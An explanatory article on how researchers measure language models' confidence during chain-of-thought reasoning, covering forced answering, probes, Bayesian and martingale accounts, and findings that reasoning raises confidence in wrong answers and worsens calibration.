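# Whether language models grow more confident as they reason

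## How a model's confidence is measured while it reasons

Language models that write out their reasoning before answering a question often become more confident, assigning their answer a higher probability after the reasoning than before it. Researchers disagree about why. The model may be gathering evidence as it reasons, or the text it writes may raise its confidence without adding evidence. Testing these explanations requires a way to measure a model's confidence in an answer it has not yet given.

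A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a digit. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a longer passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the text before it. Software usually reports these probabilities as logarithms, called "logprobs".

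A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by rewarding correct results, to write out its working before it answers. This working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and special markers open and close it. OpenAI tells developers to expect a trace of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. The model produces next-token probabilities throughout, but in the middle of a trace they apply to the next word of the working, so a high probability on "therefore" does not show which answer the model will give.

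### Forced answering

The most common way to measure confidence partway through reasoning is to interrupt the model. In this technique, called forced answering, a researcher cuts a finished trace at some point, then adds the marker that closes the reasoning and the opening words of an answer. The model must then predict the answer next, and the researcher reads the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. Repeating this at successive points in the trace gives a confidence trajectory. Lanham and colleagues used the technique in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) to check whether models relied on the reasoning they had written.

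Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut the reasoning trace after every sentence, so a trace of n sentences yields n + 1 versions, including one with no reasoning. After the marker that closes the reasoning, they add "Therefore, the final answer is" and the start of a box for the result. The model then writes an answer, always choosing the most likely token, and a program checks whether it is equivalent to the full trace's answer, so 3/2 and 1.5 count as the same.

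Confidence is easier to measure on multiple-choice questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) end the model's reasoning and begin a structured record with a field named "answer", so the model has only a letter to fill in. They apply the softmax function to the scores z of the letters A to D, which gives letter k the probability exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all four letters. The four probabilities then add up to one, however much probability the model gave to other tokens. For example, if the model gives the letters 0.36, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04 and spreads the remaining 0.40 over other tokens, the rescaled probabilities are 0.60, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07, and the 0.40 is not recorded. Boppana and colleagues also record a letter only if it is among the 20 most likely tokens.

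### Four other readings

A researcher can also stop the reasoning partway, let the model continue from that point many times with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count the share of continuations that reach the same answer. This measures which answer the model is likely to reach, which can differ sharply from the answer it would give if forced to respond immediately. Halfway through an easy calculation, nearly every continuation may arrive at the same number while a forced answer is still close to a guess. Each measurement requires many new traces, and Boppana and colleagues judge that thorough resampling takes too much computation for very large models with long traces. Small samples are also noisy. If the true share is 80%, ten continuations give an estimate with a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

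Token certainty measures how concentrated the model's prediction of the next token is, whatever that token is. Researchers can measure it without interrupting the model's reasoning and average it over a sentence or a whole trace. This takes little extra computation because the model already produces the probabilities. However, token certainty reflects confidence in the answer only indirectly, since a model can predict every word with high certainty in a sentence that lists two possible solutions. Measuring only the final answer's tokens does not remove the problem. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) point out that answer tokens can be highly likely given mistaken reasoning, and that their probabilities are often close to one.

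Stated confidence is what the model reports when someone asks how sure it is, in words or as a percentage. Anyone with access to a chatbot can collect it, but the report is generated text and may not match the model's underlying probabilities. Ma and colleagues also test a hybrid measure, in which they ask the model whether its answer is true and divide the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

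The remaining method uses a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict the model's eventual answer from its activations, the numbers passing between its layers. Boppana and colleagues use a type that pools activations from many tokens. A probe is a good check on forced answering because it doesn't disturb the trace. Forced answering also gives the model a few extra steps of computation between the cut and the reply, so it can register a conclusion that the model draws only when asked. Probes have their own bias because their training labels come from the end of the trace. If the model changed course halfway, the label poorly describes its earlier state.

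### Three quantities under one name

Studies use "confidence" for any of three probabilities: that of the model's final answer, that of the answer it currently favours, or that of the correct answer. Suppose a question has four options, A is correct, and the model ends by choosing C. Its confidence is then the probability of C under the first meaning, of whichever option it favours at that moment under the second, and of A under the third.

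| | Start of trace | Midway | End of trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct answer) | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| C (final answer) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Currently favoured answer | B, at 0.60 | A, at 0.45 | C, at 0.90 |
| Answer entropy, in bits | 1.57 | 1.78 | 0.61 |

The probability of the model's final answer rises at every checkpoint, from 0.10 to 0.30 to 0.90. The probability of the answer it favours at each checkpoint falls before it rises, and the favoured answer is different each time. The probability of the correct answer rises and then drops sharply. A chart of any of these could be labelled "confidence during reasoning", and a reader who mistook one for another would draw the wrong conclusion about what the model was doing.

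Answer entropy, in the last row, summarises all four probabilities in one number. It is the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed (H = −Σ p log₂ p). At the midway point this gives 0.52 + 0.41 + 0.52 + 0.33 = 1.78 bits. Entropy ranges from zero, when one answer is certain, to 2 bits, when all four are equally likely. Here it rises in the first half of the trace even though the probability of the eventual answer triples, because the early preference for B is weakening.

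The quantities also differ in when researchers can measure them. The favoured answer's probability can be measured while the model is still writing, which makes it the natural signal for early exit, or stopping the reasoning once the answer seems settled. The final answer's probability can be measured only after the model has finished, and measuring the correct answer's probability requires an answer key. The final answer's probability will usually be high at the end of the trace, because the final answer is by definition the one the trace led to.

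Scalena and colleagues define "step confidence" in their main text as the probability of the model's top answer at that step, but in an appendix they use the same symbol for the probability of the final answer's first token. The two values can differ widely until the model has settled on its answer, after which they coincide.

### Scoring confidence against the truth

To check whether this confidence is justified, researchers compare it with accuracy over many questions. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model gives a hundred answers with about 90% confidence and gets 70 right, that group has a gap of about 20 points. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in an answer and the outcome, which counts as 1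 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the example above, the model's wrong final answer, C at 0.90, contributes 0.81, close to the worst possible score of 1. Stopping midway with the right answer, A at 0.45, would have contributed 0.30.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Because AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, a model that gives all its right answers 99% confidence and all its wrong ones 98% has a perfect AUROC, but it is poorly calibrated if half its answers are wrong. Confidence scores can therefore be excellent for choosing the better of two answers even when they are poor estimates of how often the model is right.

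Such comparisons need questions with agreed answers, and most of these come from a few benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and many of the questions test recall. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. GSM8K has grade-school arithmetic word problems. MATH has competition problems, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 of them. AIME is a harder American school competition whose answers are whole numbers.

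### Where forced answering misleads

Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning can distort the measurement, because the model must continue from text it would not have written, in which the reasoning stops without a conclusion and an answer begins. Boppana and colleagues found signs of this problem in smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. In the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), forced answers early in the trace predicted the model's eventual choice about as well as a probe did. In the second half, forced answers became less accurate, even though the model was approaching its conclusion. The probe stayed accurate, so the interruption is a more likely cause of the drop than the model becoming less settled on an answer. The problem shrinks with scale. In the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671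 billion parameters, forced answers at the start of MMLU traces predicted the eventual choice more often than the probe did when the two disagreed.

When an answer is longer than one token, researchers often read only the first token's probability, but different answers can share that token. Scalena and colleagues give an AIME problem on which the model's final answer was 49. Its first token was "4", which also begins 40, 44, 406 and 420. The model was producing such candidates at earlier cuts, so a high probability on "4" could have meant any of them. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer would separate the candidates. For example, if "4" has a probability of 0.9 and "9" follows it half the time, 49 has a probability of 0.45.

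Scalena and colleagues instead discarded every trace that had a collision with the final answer. This removed about 9% of traces on average. The rate was 11 to 12% on MATH-500, where many answers are formulas, and at most 1.24% on GPQA-Diamond, where the answer is a letter. On AIME 2025 it ranged from 0.82% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to 56.67% for one of Google's Gemma 4 models, which tended to write its final answer as a sum, such as 21+56−7=70, after earlier guesses like 21. Comparisons between models on AIME 2025 therefore use very different fractions of each model's traces.

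The wording of the prompt also affects the measurement. Boppana and colleagues used different prompts for different models, choosing those that most often made each model reply with a letter at once. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" pushes the model to commit when it might otherwise have kept deliberating. A confidence of 90% in a forced answer halfway through a trace is evidence about what the model would say if stopped there, but it does not establish that the model had finished weighing the alternatives.

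### Which models can be studied

To follow a trajectory by forced answering, a researcher needs the full text of the trace and the probabilities of the possible answers. The main commercial providers now withhold much of this. OpenAI releases summaries of the reasoning instead of the raw tokens. *Using GPT-6*, also from OpenAI, requires developers to remove requests for logprobs whenever reasoning is on. Developers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. They can in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which implies that these models can still return probabilities, but only when there is no trace to follow.

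Anthropic's position is similar. According to its *Thinking* documentation, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a separate model, but on current models they have to request it. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* covers probabilities only for requests in OpenAI's format, for which the service ignores logprobs settings and always leaves the logprobs field empty.

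On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned logprobs but the newer models did not. A reply confirmed that the omission was intentional for the 3.X models.

Access to models' reasoning and token probabilities used to be wider. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, whereas the Claude 4 models return summaries. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users obtained token probabilities from GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4. But several of those models returned a server error when a user asked for two or more alternatives to each token, which are needed to compare four options.

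Researchers therefore use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Boppana and colleagues mainly study DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and Scalena and colleagues mainly study gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4. Outsiders can still collect stated confidence from closed models, or count how often complete answers agree, since both methods need only finished text. But they cannot use forced answering to check whether confidence changes in the same way in the strongest commercial systems.

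## Why confidence rises if reasoning is Bayesian inference

One explanation of rising confidence treats reasoning as Bayesian inference, which means revising probabilities based on evidence. On this account, the model starts with a probability for each possible answer, based on the question alone. It then uses each reasoning step as evidence, shifting probability towards the answers that fit the step best.

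Under Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer after a reasoning step equals its probability before the step, multiplied by how likely the step is given that answer and divided by how likely the step is overall. *Few-Shot Multimodal Medical Imaging* (2025), a theoretical paper on diagnosis from scans, expresses chain of thought with this formula. Suppose a model gives two answers, X and Y, a probability of 50% each, and then writes a step that is four times as likely in traces that end in X as in traces that end in Y. The odds of X against Y go from 1:1 to 4:1, and the probability of X rises from 50% to 80%.

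In that example, the unknown is the answer the model will eventually give, and the rule holds exactly for it. The dispute over rising confidence is largely about whether the step is also good evidence about the correct answer.

### Averaging over possible traces

A language model implicitly assigns a probability to every trace it could write and to every answer that could follow. Call the question Q, the trace C and the answer A. The probability of getting a particular trace and then a particular answer is p(C|Q) × p(A|Q,C), a factorisation that *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses to separate the writing of the reasoning from the step to the answer. Adding this up over all possible traces gives the probability of the answer before the reasoning starts:

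p(A|Q) = Σ_C p(C|Q) p(A|Q,C)

If 60% of a model's reasoning traces lead to the answer 7 and the rest lead to 9, the probability that it will answer 7 is 0.6 before it starts reasoning.

The same sum works partway through a trace. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, define the probability of an answer at a given point as its average over everything the model might write next, and they estimate it by resampling continuations. Let C_k be the first k steps and p_k(a) the probability of one fixed answer a after those steps. Averaged over every step s that the model might write next, the new probability is

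Σ_s p(s|Q,C_k) p(a|Q,C_k,s) = p_k(a)

So the next step may raise or lower the probability of a, but the average change is zero. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. *BRIAR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training reasoning models, derives this property for the probability that a trace will end in an answer that an automatic checker accepts.

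Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* that if a rational agent expected its estimate to rise, it would already have raised it. The agent may be able to predict that the next change will be small, but not whether it will be up or down.

Resampled probabilities satisfy the martingale property whether or not the model reasons rationally. The property follows from the rules of probability for any program that writes text by random draws, as long as the continuations come from the same model with the same sampling settings as the trace. A model that merely talks itself into its answers, as the rival account has it, would therefore satisfy it too. The property tests rationality only when researchers measure confidence in some other way. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) does this by having a second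 model judge the beliefs expressed in the text.

### Why confidence rises all the same

Experiments on rising confidence usually measure the probability of the answer the model currently favours, or of the one it ends up giving. That probability can rise on average even if the probability of every fixed answer stays level on average.

In the earlier example, the model gives X and Y 50% each. If the next step is equally likely to produce an 80/20 split in favour of X or Y, the average probability of X after the step is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, as the martingale property requires.

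| | Before the step | After the step, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of X | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the favoured answer | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Probability of the eventual answer | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Answer entropy, in bits | 1.00 | 0.72 |

The favoured answer has a probability of 0.80 whichever way the step goes. In general, the favoured answer's probability cannot fall on average, because the maximum is a convex function, which means that the average of the largest values is at least as large as the largest of the averages. The expected rise is zero when the same answer is sure to remain the favourite. If X is at 0.90 and the next step is equally likely to take it to 0.85 or 0.95, the favoured answer's expected probability is still 0.90.

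Entropy, by contrast, is a concave function of the probabilities, so its expected value cannot rise. The expected fall equals the amount of information the step provides about the eventual answer, which is 0.28 bits here. A particular step can still raise entropy, for instance when the model finds a flaw in its working.

The probability of the eventual answer rises because of selection. In a set of 100 traces, 50 might take a step towards X, which puts the probability of X at 0.8, and 50 a step towards Y, which puts it at 0.2. Fifty traces will then end in X, of which 40 stepped towards X and 10 towards Y. Across these 50 traces, the probability of X after the step averages (40 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2) / 50 = 0.68. Across the 50 traces that end in Y, it averages 0.32. The average over all 100 traces is still 0.50, so the rise appears only when a researcher sorts the traces by their final answer.

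Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for the correct answer in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*. Among traces that end correctly, the average probability of finishing correctly when the rest of the trace is resampled never falls from one token to the next. They say this reflects the intuition that chain of thought accumulates evidence. However, the same proof works for any wrong answer, so the average probability of finishing with a particular mistake also never falls among traces that end in it.

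The theorem is about the average over many traces, and single traces are much more erratic. Bachmann and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and kept the correct ones, leaving out problems that a model always solved. The probability of success rose without notable reversals in 15% to 45% of these traces, depending on the model. They describe the reversals as going against their theorem, but a theorem about the average allows the probability to fall in any single trace.

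A rise in the probability of success can come from a lucky guess. Bachmann and colleagues found that in 20% of the correct traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, the probability rose very late, a pattern they link to guessing. In one trace, Qwen3-0.6B gave the correct answer, 80, after a long stretch of working that did not lead to it, and described the number as a guess. The probability of success had stayed low almost until the end. That trace is consistent with a martingale, since a guess that is unlikely to be right is sometimes right.

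### Movement and uncertainty

The martingale property also limits how much probabilities should move. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) uses this limit to test whether someone's changing beliefs could be those of a Bayesian. For a question with two possible outcomes, movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability p of one outcome, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds and zero at certainty. A Bayesian's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In the example above, the probability of X changes by 0.3 in either direction, so the movement is 0.09. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.16, which is also a change of 0.09.

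The proof takes a line of algebra. If a step takes the probability from p to p′, then movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

The first factor on the right is fixed before the step, and the second averages zero because the expected value of p′ is p.

When a series of beliefs ends in certainty, all the initial uncertainty is gone, so the expected total movement equals the starting value of p(1 − p). Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone who watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance of two heads, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the estimate drops to zero and stays there, a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the estimate rises to 50% and then goes to zero or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

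Yang and colleagues prove the same identity for reasoning traces, where p is the chance of passing the checker. Once p is close to zero or one, later steps can change it very little on average. The model's next-token predictions may still be uncertain then, because it can phrase an unnecessary check in many ways.

Beliefs that move more, on average, than uncertainty falls suggest overreaction to new evidence or neglect of what was already known, while beliefs that move less suggest underreaction or confirmation bias. Augenblick and Rabin studied more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty could justify.

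The test can't detect predictable changes in belief when p is 0.5, because the factor 2p − 1 is then zero, and movement equals the fall in uncertainty whatever happens next. If every trace in the example had moved to 80% for X, both numbers would still be 0.09, even though the direction was completely predictable. The test works better when p is further from 0.5. If X starts at 60% and every trace moves it to 80%, movement is 0.04 while uncertainty falls by 0.08, a clear sign that beliefs are moving further in the direction they already leaned.

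Augenblick and Rabin calculate that random error in the measured probabilities also adds to the apparent excess of movement, by twice the error's variance at each step. If a researcher estimates a probability near 0.5 from ten continuations, the error adds 0.05 per step, more than half of the genuine movement in the 80/20 example. With the 128 continuations that Bachmann and colleagues use, it adds about 0.004. Akke and colleagues corrected for this kind of bias when they tested five language models that were choosing chemistry and biology experiments, and still found that the models overreacted to new results.

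### How reasoning can be evidence when no new data arrive

The models in that study received new experimental results at each round, whereas a model reasoning about a fixed question receives only its own text. An ideal Bayesian would immediately draw every conclusion that follows from the question and its existing knowledge, so it would learn nothing by writing those conclusions down. The Bayesian account therefore needs an explanation of what the reasoning steps add.

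*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) proposes that reasoning connects facts a model learned separately. Its example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's page on France names the capital but rarely describes its weather, which is covered on the page on Paris. A model trained on such pages may have learned only a weak direct link between France and an oceanic climate. If it first writes that the capital is Paris, it can use two links it has learned well, from France to Paris and from Paris to an oceanic climate.

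In symbols, let u be what the model knows, w what it has to predict, and v something in between that carries all of u's influence on w. Then

P(w|u) = Σ_v P(w|v) P(v|u)

Prystawski and colleagues prove that reasoning through intermediate variables helps in a simple case, a chain of variables in which the learner sees only neighbouring pairs during training. For two variables that never appeared together, the learner's direct estimate is uniform, giving every possible value the same probability. Its estimates for neighbours are a mixture of the true probabilities and uniform ones, so combining them along the chain preserves some information about the true probabilities and gives a more accurate estimate.

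They then tested the idea on small transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They built ten networks, each with 100 yes-or-no variables that influence one another, and trained a separate model on a million samples from each network. Every sample showed only a cluster of nearby variables, and the two variables in each of 25 strongly related pairs never appeared together in training. The researchers asked each model for the probability of one variable's value in such a pair given the other's, either directly or after the model had generated values for other variables it chose. They averaged the second kind of estimate over ten runs.

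With these local samples, generating intermediate variables made the estimates much more accurate, but only if those variables were relevant. Reasoning made little difference when training samples contained nearly all the variables at once. It also didn't help when the clusters came from a different network, so that variables seen together had little to do with each other. The models' estimates then moved towards each variable's base rate, because the models had learned no reliable relationships to reason through. A model trained on nearly complete samples, including the relevant pairs, needed over three times as much training to predict directly as accurately as a locally trained model did with reasoning.

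These were toy worlds, but larger models show a similar benefit on explicit probability problems. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports a simple task about proteins in which Gemma-4-31B-it had to update the probabilities of a few hypotheses. Without reasoning, the model correctly identified the most probable hypothesis but gave it the wrong probability. With reasoning on, it calculated the likelihood of the data under each hypothesis in turn and reached the exact answer, which it then kept checking.

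This kind of gain complicates the use of the martingale property as a test of rationality. Suppose a model gives "oceanic" a probability of 30% when forced to answer the climate question at once, and 95% after naming Paris, which it does in nearly every trace. The rise is predictable, so the forced answers violate the martingale property. Yet the model has become more accurate by using knowledge it already had. An agent with unlimited computing power would have used that knowledge in its first answer, but a model can do only limited computation per token, so a predictable rise in its confidence may be a sign of useful reasoning.

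### Bayesian claims about other unknowns

*Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also describes chain of thought as Bayesian, but there the unknown is the task illustrated by the worked examples in a prompt. The paper shows that the model's output approximates that of a Bayesian who infers the task from the examples. The error from misidentifying the task shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows, while error from imperfect training remains. This result explains why more examples help, but it does not imply that a model's confidence in an answer should grow over the course of a single trace.

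*Probabilistic Chain-of-Thought* (Saravanakumar, Wesenie and colleagues, 2026) treats reasoning steps as a hidden Markov model, in which each step has an unseen state, correct or incorrect, that influences the next step's state and can be inferred only from noisy evidence. An algorithm works forwards and backwards along the chain to estimate each step's chance of being correct, so an early mistake lowers the estimates for every step built on it. On MATH and GSM8K, this cut calibration error by 76% compared with the best simple rule. Using the estimates to decide when to reconsider raised accuracy by 14.7 percentage points while using twice as many tokens. The added algorithm performs the Bayesian inference, so its success does not show that the language model updates its own probabilities in the same way. The need for such a correction suggests that the model's step-by-step confidence does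 not adjust enough for earlier errors.

### Limits of the account

Most confidence trajectories come from forced answers, which the martingale derivation does not cover. The derivation follows the probability of a single event, the answer at the end of the trace, while the model continues normally. To force each answer, the researcher inserts new text, so the forced answers at two successive points respond to different inputs. The rules of probability do not require the later probabilities to average to the earlier one. They must do so only if the model is coherent in a stronger sense, giving the same probabilities on average whether it answers now or later.

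Research on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, suggests that models often lack this kind of coherence. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, gave models from the Llama-2, Mistral and GPT families a series of random observations and let them generate more. If a Bayesian sees 50 coin flips and then imagines further ones, their probability of heads stays the same on average, because imagined flips contain no new information about the coin. Most of the models roughly followed this rule over 25 generated flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but they drifted more often over 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, all but GPT-3.5 clearly broke the rule even on the shorter runs. Falck and colleagues call the drift "introspective hallucinations", since the models' predictions changed in response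 to their own output.

Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, trace the violations to positional encodings, the signals that mark each token's position in a transformer. These make the model's predictions depend on the order of the examples, which a Bayesian would ignore for coin flips. They calculate that the violations shrink roughly in proportion to log n / n as the number of examples n grows, and that predictions averaged over many orderings are close to the best possible. In their experiments on GPT-3, averaging over about 20 orderings cut the variance of the predictions to a quarter.

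Neither result carries over directly to reasoning. Order matters in a proof, unlike in a series of coin flips, so shuffling the steps of a reasoning trace is not a remedy, and the trace's dependence on order is not a flaw. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) comes closer by asking a model for a series of complete attempts at the same question, each with its own reasoning and answer, and checking for drift from one attempt to the next. The coin-flip experiments do show that a model's own output can shift its predictions even when that output contains no information, which is the mechanism the self-persuasion account depends on.

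A model can update its confidence coherently and still be wrong. If it has learned a wrong formula, it might begin a geometry problem undecided between two answers, recall the formula, and move to 99% on the wrong one. Its probabilities could still follow a martingale exactly, with movement matching the fall in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that people who update correctly from mistaken beliefs about how the evidence arises will pass their test. Adding the true outcome to the end of each series of beliefs exposes many of these cases, because a drop from 99% to zero is a very large movement. For a language model, the true outcome comes from an answer key.

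## Seven models on MMLU, with and without reasoning

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, compared seven models' answers to all of MMLU, more than 15,000 questions, with and without written reasoning. Because MMLU has an answer key, they could check whether reasoning makes a model surer of its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Five of the models are small open-weight ones with 7 to 11 billion parameters: Meta's Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2, Mistral-7B, Google's Gemma-2-9B, and 01.AI's Yi-1.5-9B. The other two are OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. All seven date from 2023 or 2024 and none is a reasoning model, so Fu and colleagues used the prompt to control whether the models reasoned in writing.

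The researchers had each model answer every question twice. They instructed it once to reply with only the letter of its answer, and once to think step by step, considering at least three steps, before giving the letter. Both prompts contained the same sample question and required the same format for the letter. The researchers recorded the probability of the option the model chose, so they compared confidence before any reasoning with confidence after all of it. The chosen option could differ between the two prompts.

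Average confidence rose with reasoning in all seven models. The models were generally more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, but reasoning raised their confidence in both, and more so in the wrong ones. Reasoning also moved the probabilities close to one, again more strongly for wrong answers.

The rise in confidence also appears outside MMLU. In *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested six Llama and Gemma models of up to 70 billion parameters on nine sets of arithmetic, common-sense and symbolic problems. When prompted to reason step by step, the models gave higher and more concentrated probabilities at the point where they stated their answers. However, the measurement included the words "answer is" as well as the answer itself, so part of the rise may be certainty about phrasing.

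### Whether better accuracy explains the rise

The models also became more accurate overall when they reasoned, which would raise average confidence by itself. Suppose a model is 90% confident in its right answers and 60% confident in its wrong ones. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, its average confidence rises from 78% to 81%, even though it is no more confident in either kind of answer. Fu and colleagues found that confidence rose for both right and wrong answers, so better accuracy cannot be the whole explanation. Confidence in wrong answers also rose considerably on subjects such as history and moral disputes, where reasoning barely changed accuracy and often lowered it.

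Even when answers are split by correctness, average confidence in wrong answers could rise without the model becoming surer of any mistake, because the two prompts produce different sets of wrong answers. Suppose a model answering directly gets 40 questions wrong, 20 at 50% confidence and 20 at 90%, for an average of 70%. If reasoning corrects the 20 mistakes made at 50% confidence and changes nothing else, the average confidence in wrong answers rises to 90%.

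To address this, Fu and colleagues separately analyzed the questions where a model chose the same option under both prompts. Accuracy on those questions is identical with and without reasoning, so any change in calibration comes from a change in confidence. The table gives the expected calibration error (lower is better).

| Model | All questions, direct | All questions, with reasoning | Same answer, direct | Same answer, with reasoning |
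|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

On the same-answer questions, calibration got worse in every model because confidence rose more than accuracy justified. Some rise would be reasonable, since an answer that reasoning leaves unchanged is more likely to be right than one it overturns. An ideal Bayesian would also become more confident in such answers, but its calibration would not get worse.

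Reasoning raised confidence in unchanged answers by an estimated 15 or so percentage points in the two Llama models but by only 2 points in GPT-4o. These figures assume that each model is overconfident at every level of confidence, so that its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Over all questions, calibration improved slightly in both OpenAI models because their accuracy rose more than their confidence.

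The finding that confidence rises more for wrong answers is harder to interpret, because right answers start with probabilities closer to one and have less room to rise. If reasoning takes a model's right answers from 90% to 98% and its wrong ones from 60% to 85%, the wrong answers gain 25 points and the right ones only 8. But the odds rise proportionally more for the right answers, from 9:1 to 49:1, than for the wrong ones, from 1.5:1 to about 5.7:1. The same-answer results do not resolve this, because they combine right and wrong answers in one score.

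### The self-persuasion account

Fu and colleagues suggest that confidence rises because the models' own arguments influence their answers. On this self-persuasion account, once a model has written reasoning that supports one option, that option's letter is a likely continuation, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

The sample question in the prompts shows how reasoning could make a model more confident. It asks for the average speed of a car that travels at 60 km/h for two hours and then at 80 km/h for three hours. The car covers 360 kilometres in five hours, so the correct answer is 72 km/h, which is option b. Once a model has written "72 km/h", it only has to match the number to a letter. A model that mistakenly averaged the two speeds would write "70 km/h", which is option a, and the letter would be just as easy to predict.

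The probability of the letter therefore barely reflects the chance that the working is wrong. Suppose a model mistakenly averages the speeds in 30% of its traces, calculates correctly in the rest, and always gives a probability of 99% to the letter that matches its result. The 99% is an accurate prediction of what the model will write next, which is consistent with the Bayesian account, but it is far too high as an estimate of whether the answer is correct, because the model is right only 70% of the time.

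Two of Fu and colleagues' traces suggest that confidence depends on more than the quality of the argument. In one, a model was asked which of four signs is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. It described all four as symptoms but still chose the correct option, with a probability about 10 points higher than when it answered directly. Its reasoning did not support that choice, so persuasion by argument does not easily explain the increase. In the other, a model reasoned coherently to a wrong answer about a moral question and gave that answer a probability of 94%, compared with more than 99% when the reasoning was correct. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that final confidence still has some value. These are only two hand-picked traces, so they can only illustrate these possibilities.

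Fu and colleagues compare the effect with one in people, but only as an analogy, and they ran no experiments on people. Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) reviews experiments in which people had to explain or imagine a possibility, and afterwards considered it more likely to be true. Koehler argues that they temporarily assume the possibility is true and check how well it fits the evidence. This changes how they see the problem and what information they look for, at the expense of viable alternatives. The comparison with language models is loose, because people in these experiments had a particular possibility to explain, whereas Fu and colleagues asked the models to reason before choosing. It would be closer if a model already leaned towards an option when it started writing, which *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) assumes in its formal model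 of stated confidence.

### Testing the account on questions about images

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested a similar explanation on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In what they call "implicit answer conditioning", the reasoning converges on a conclusion before the model writes its answer, which makes the answer predictable whether or not it is right. They ran four models on four benchmarks, with and without a step-by-step prompt, and measured confidence as the product of the answer's token probabilities.

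Reasoning made calibration worse in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. In the worst case, InternVL3-9B on a set of expert-level questions, calibration error rose from 0.168 to 0.468. Welch and colleagues also had each model answer every question ten times and measured confidence as the share of answers that matched the most common one. Reasoning improved the calibration of this measure in all 16 combinations. The car example suggests why. Repeated attempts would show that the model sometimes gets a different speed, which is not visible in the token probabilities of a single trace.

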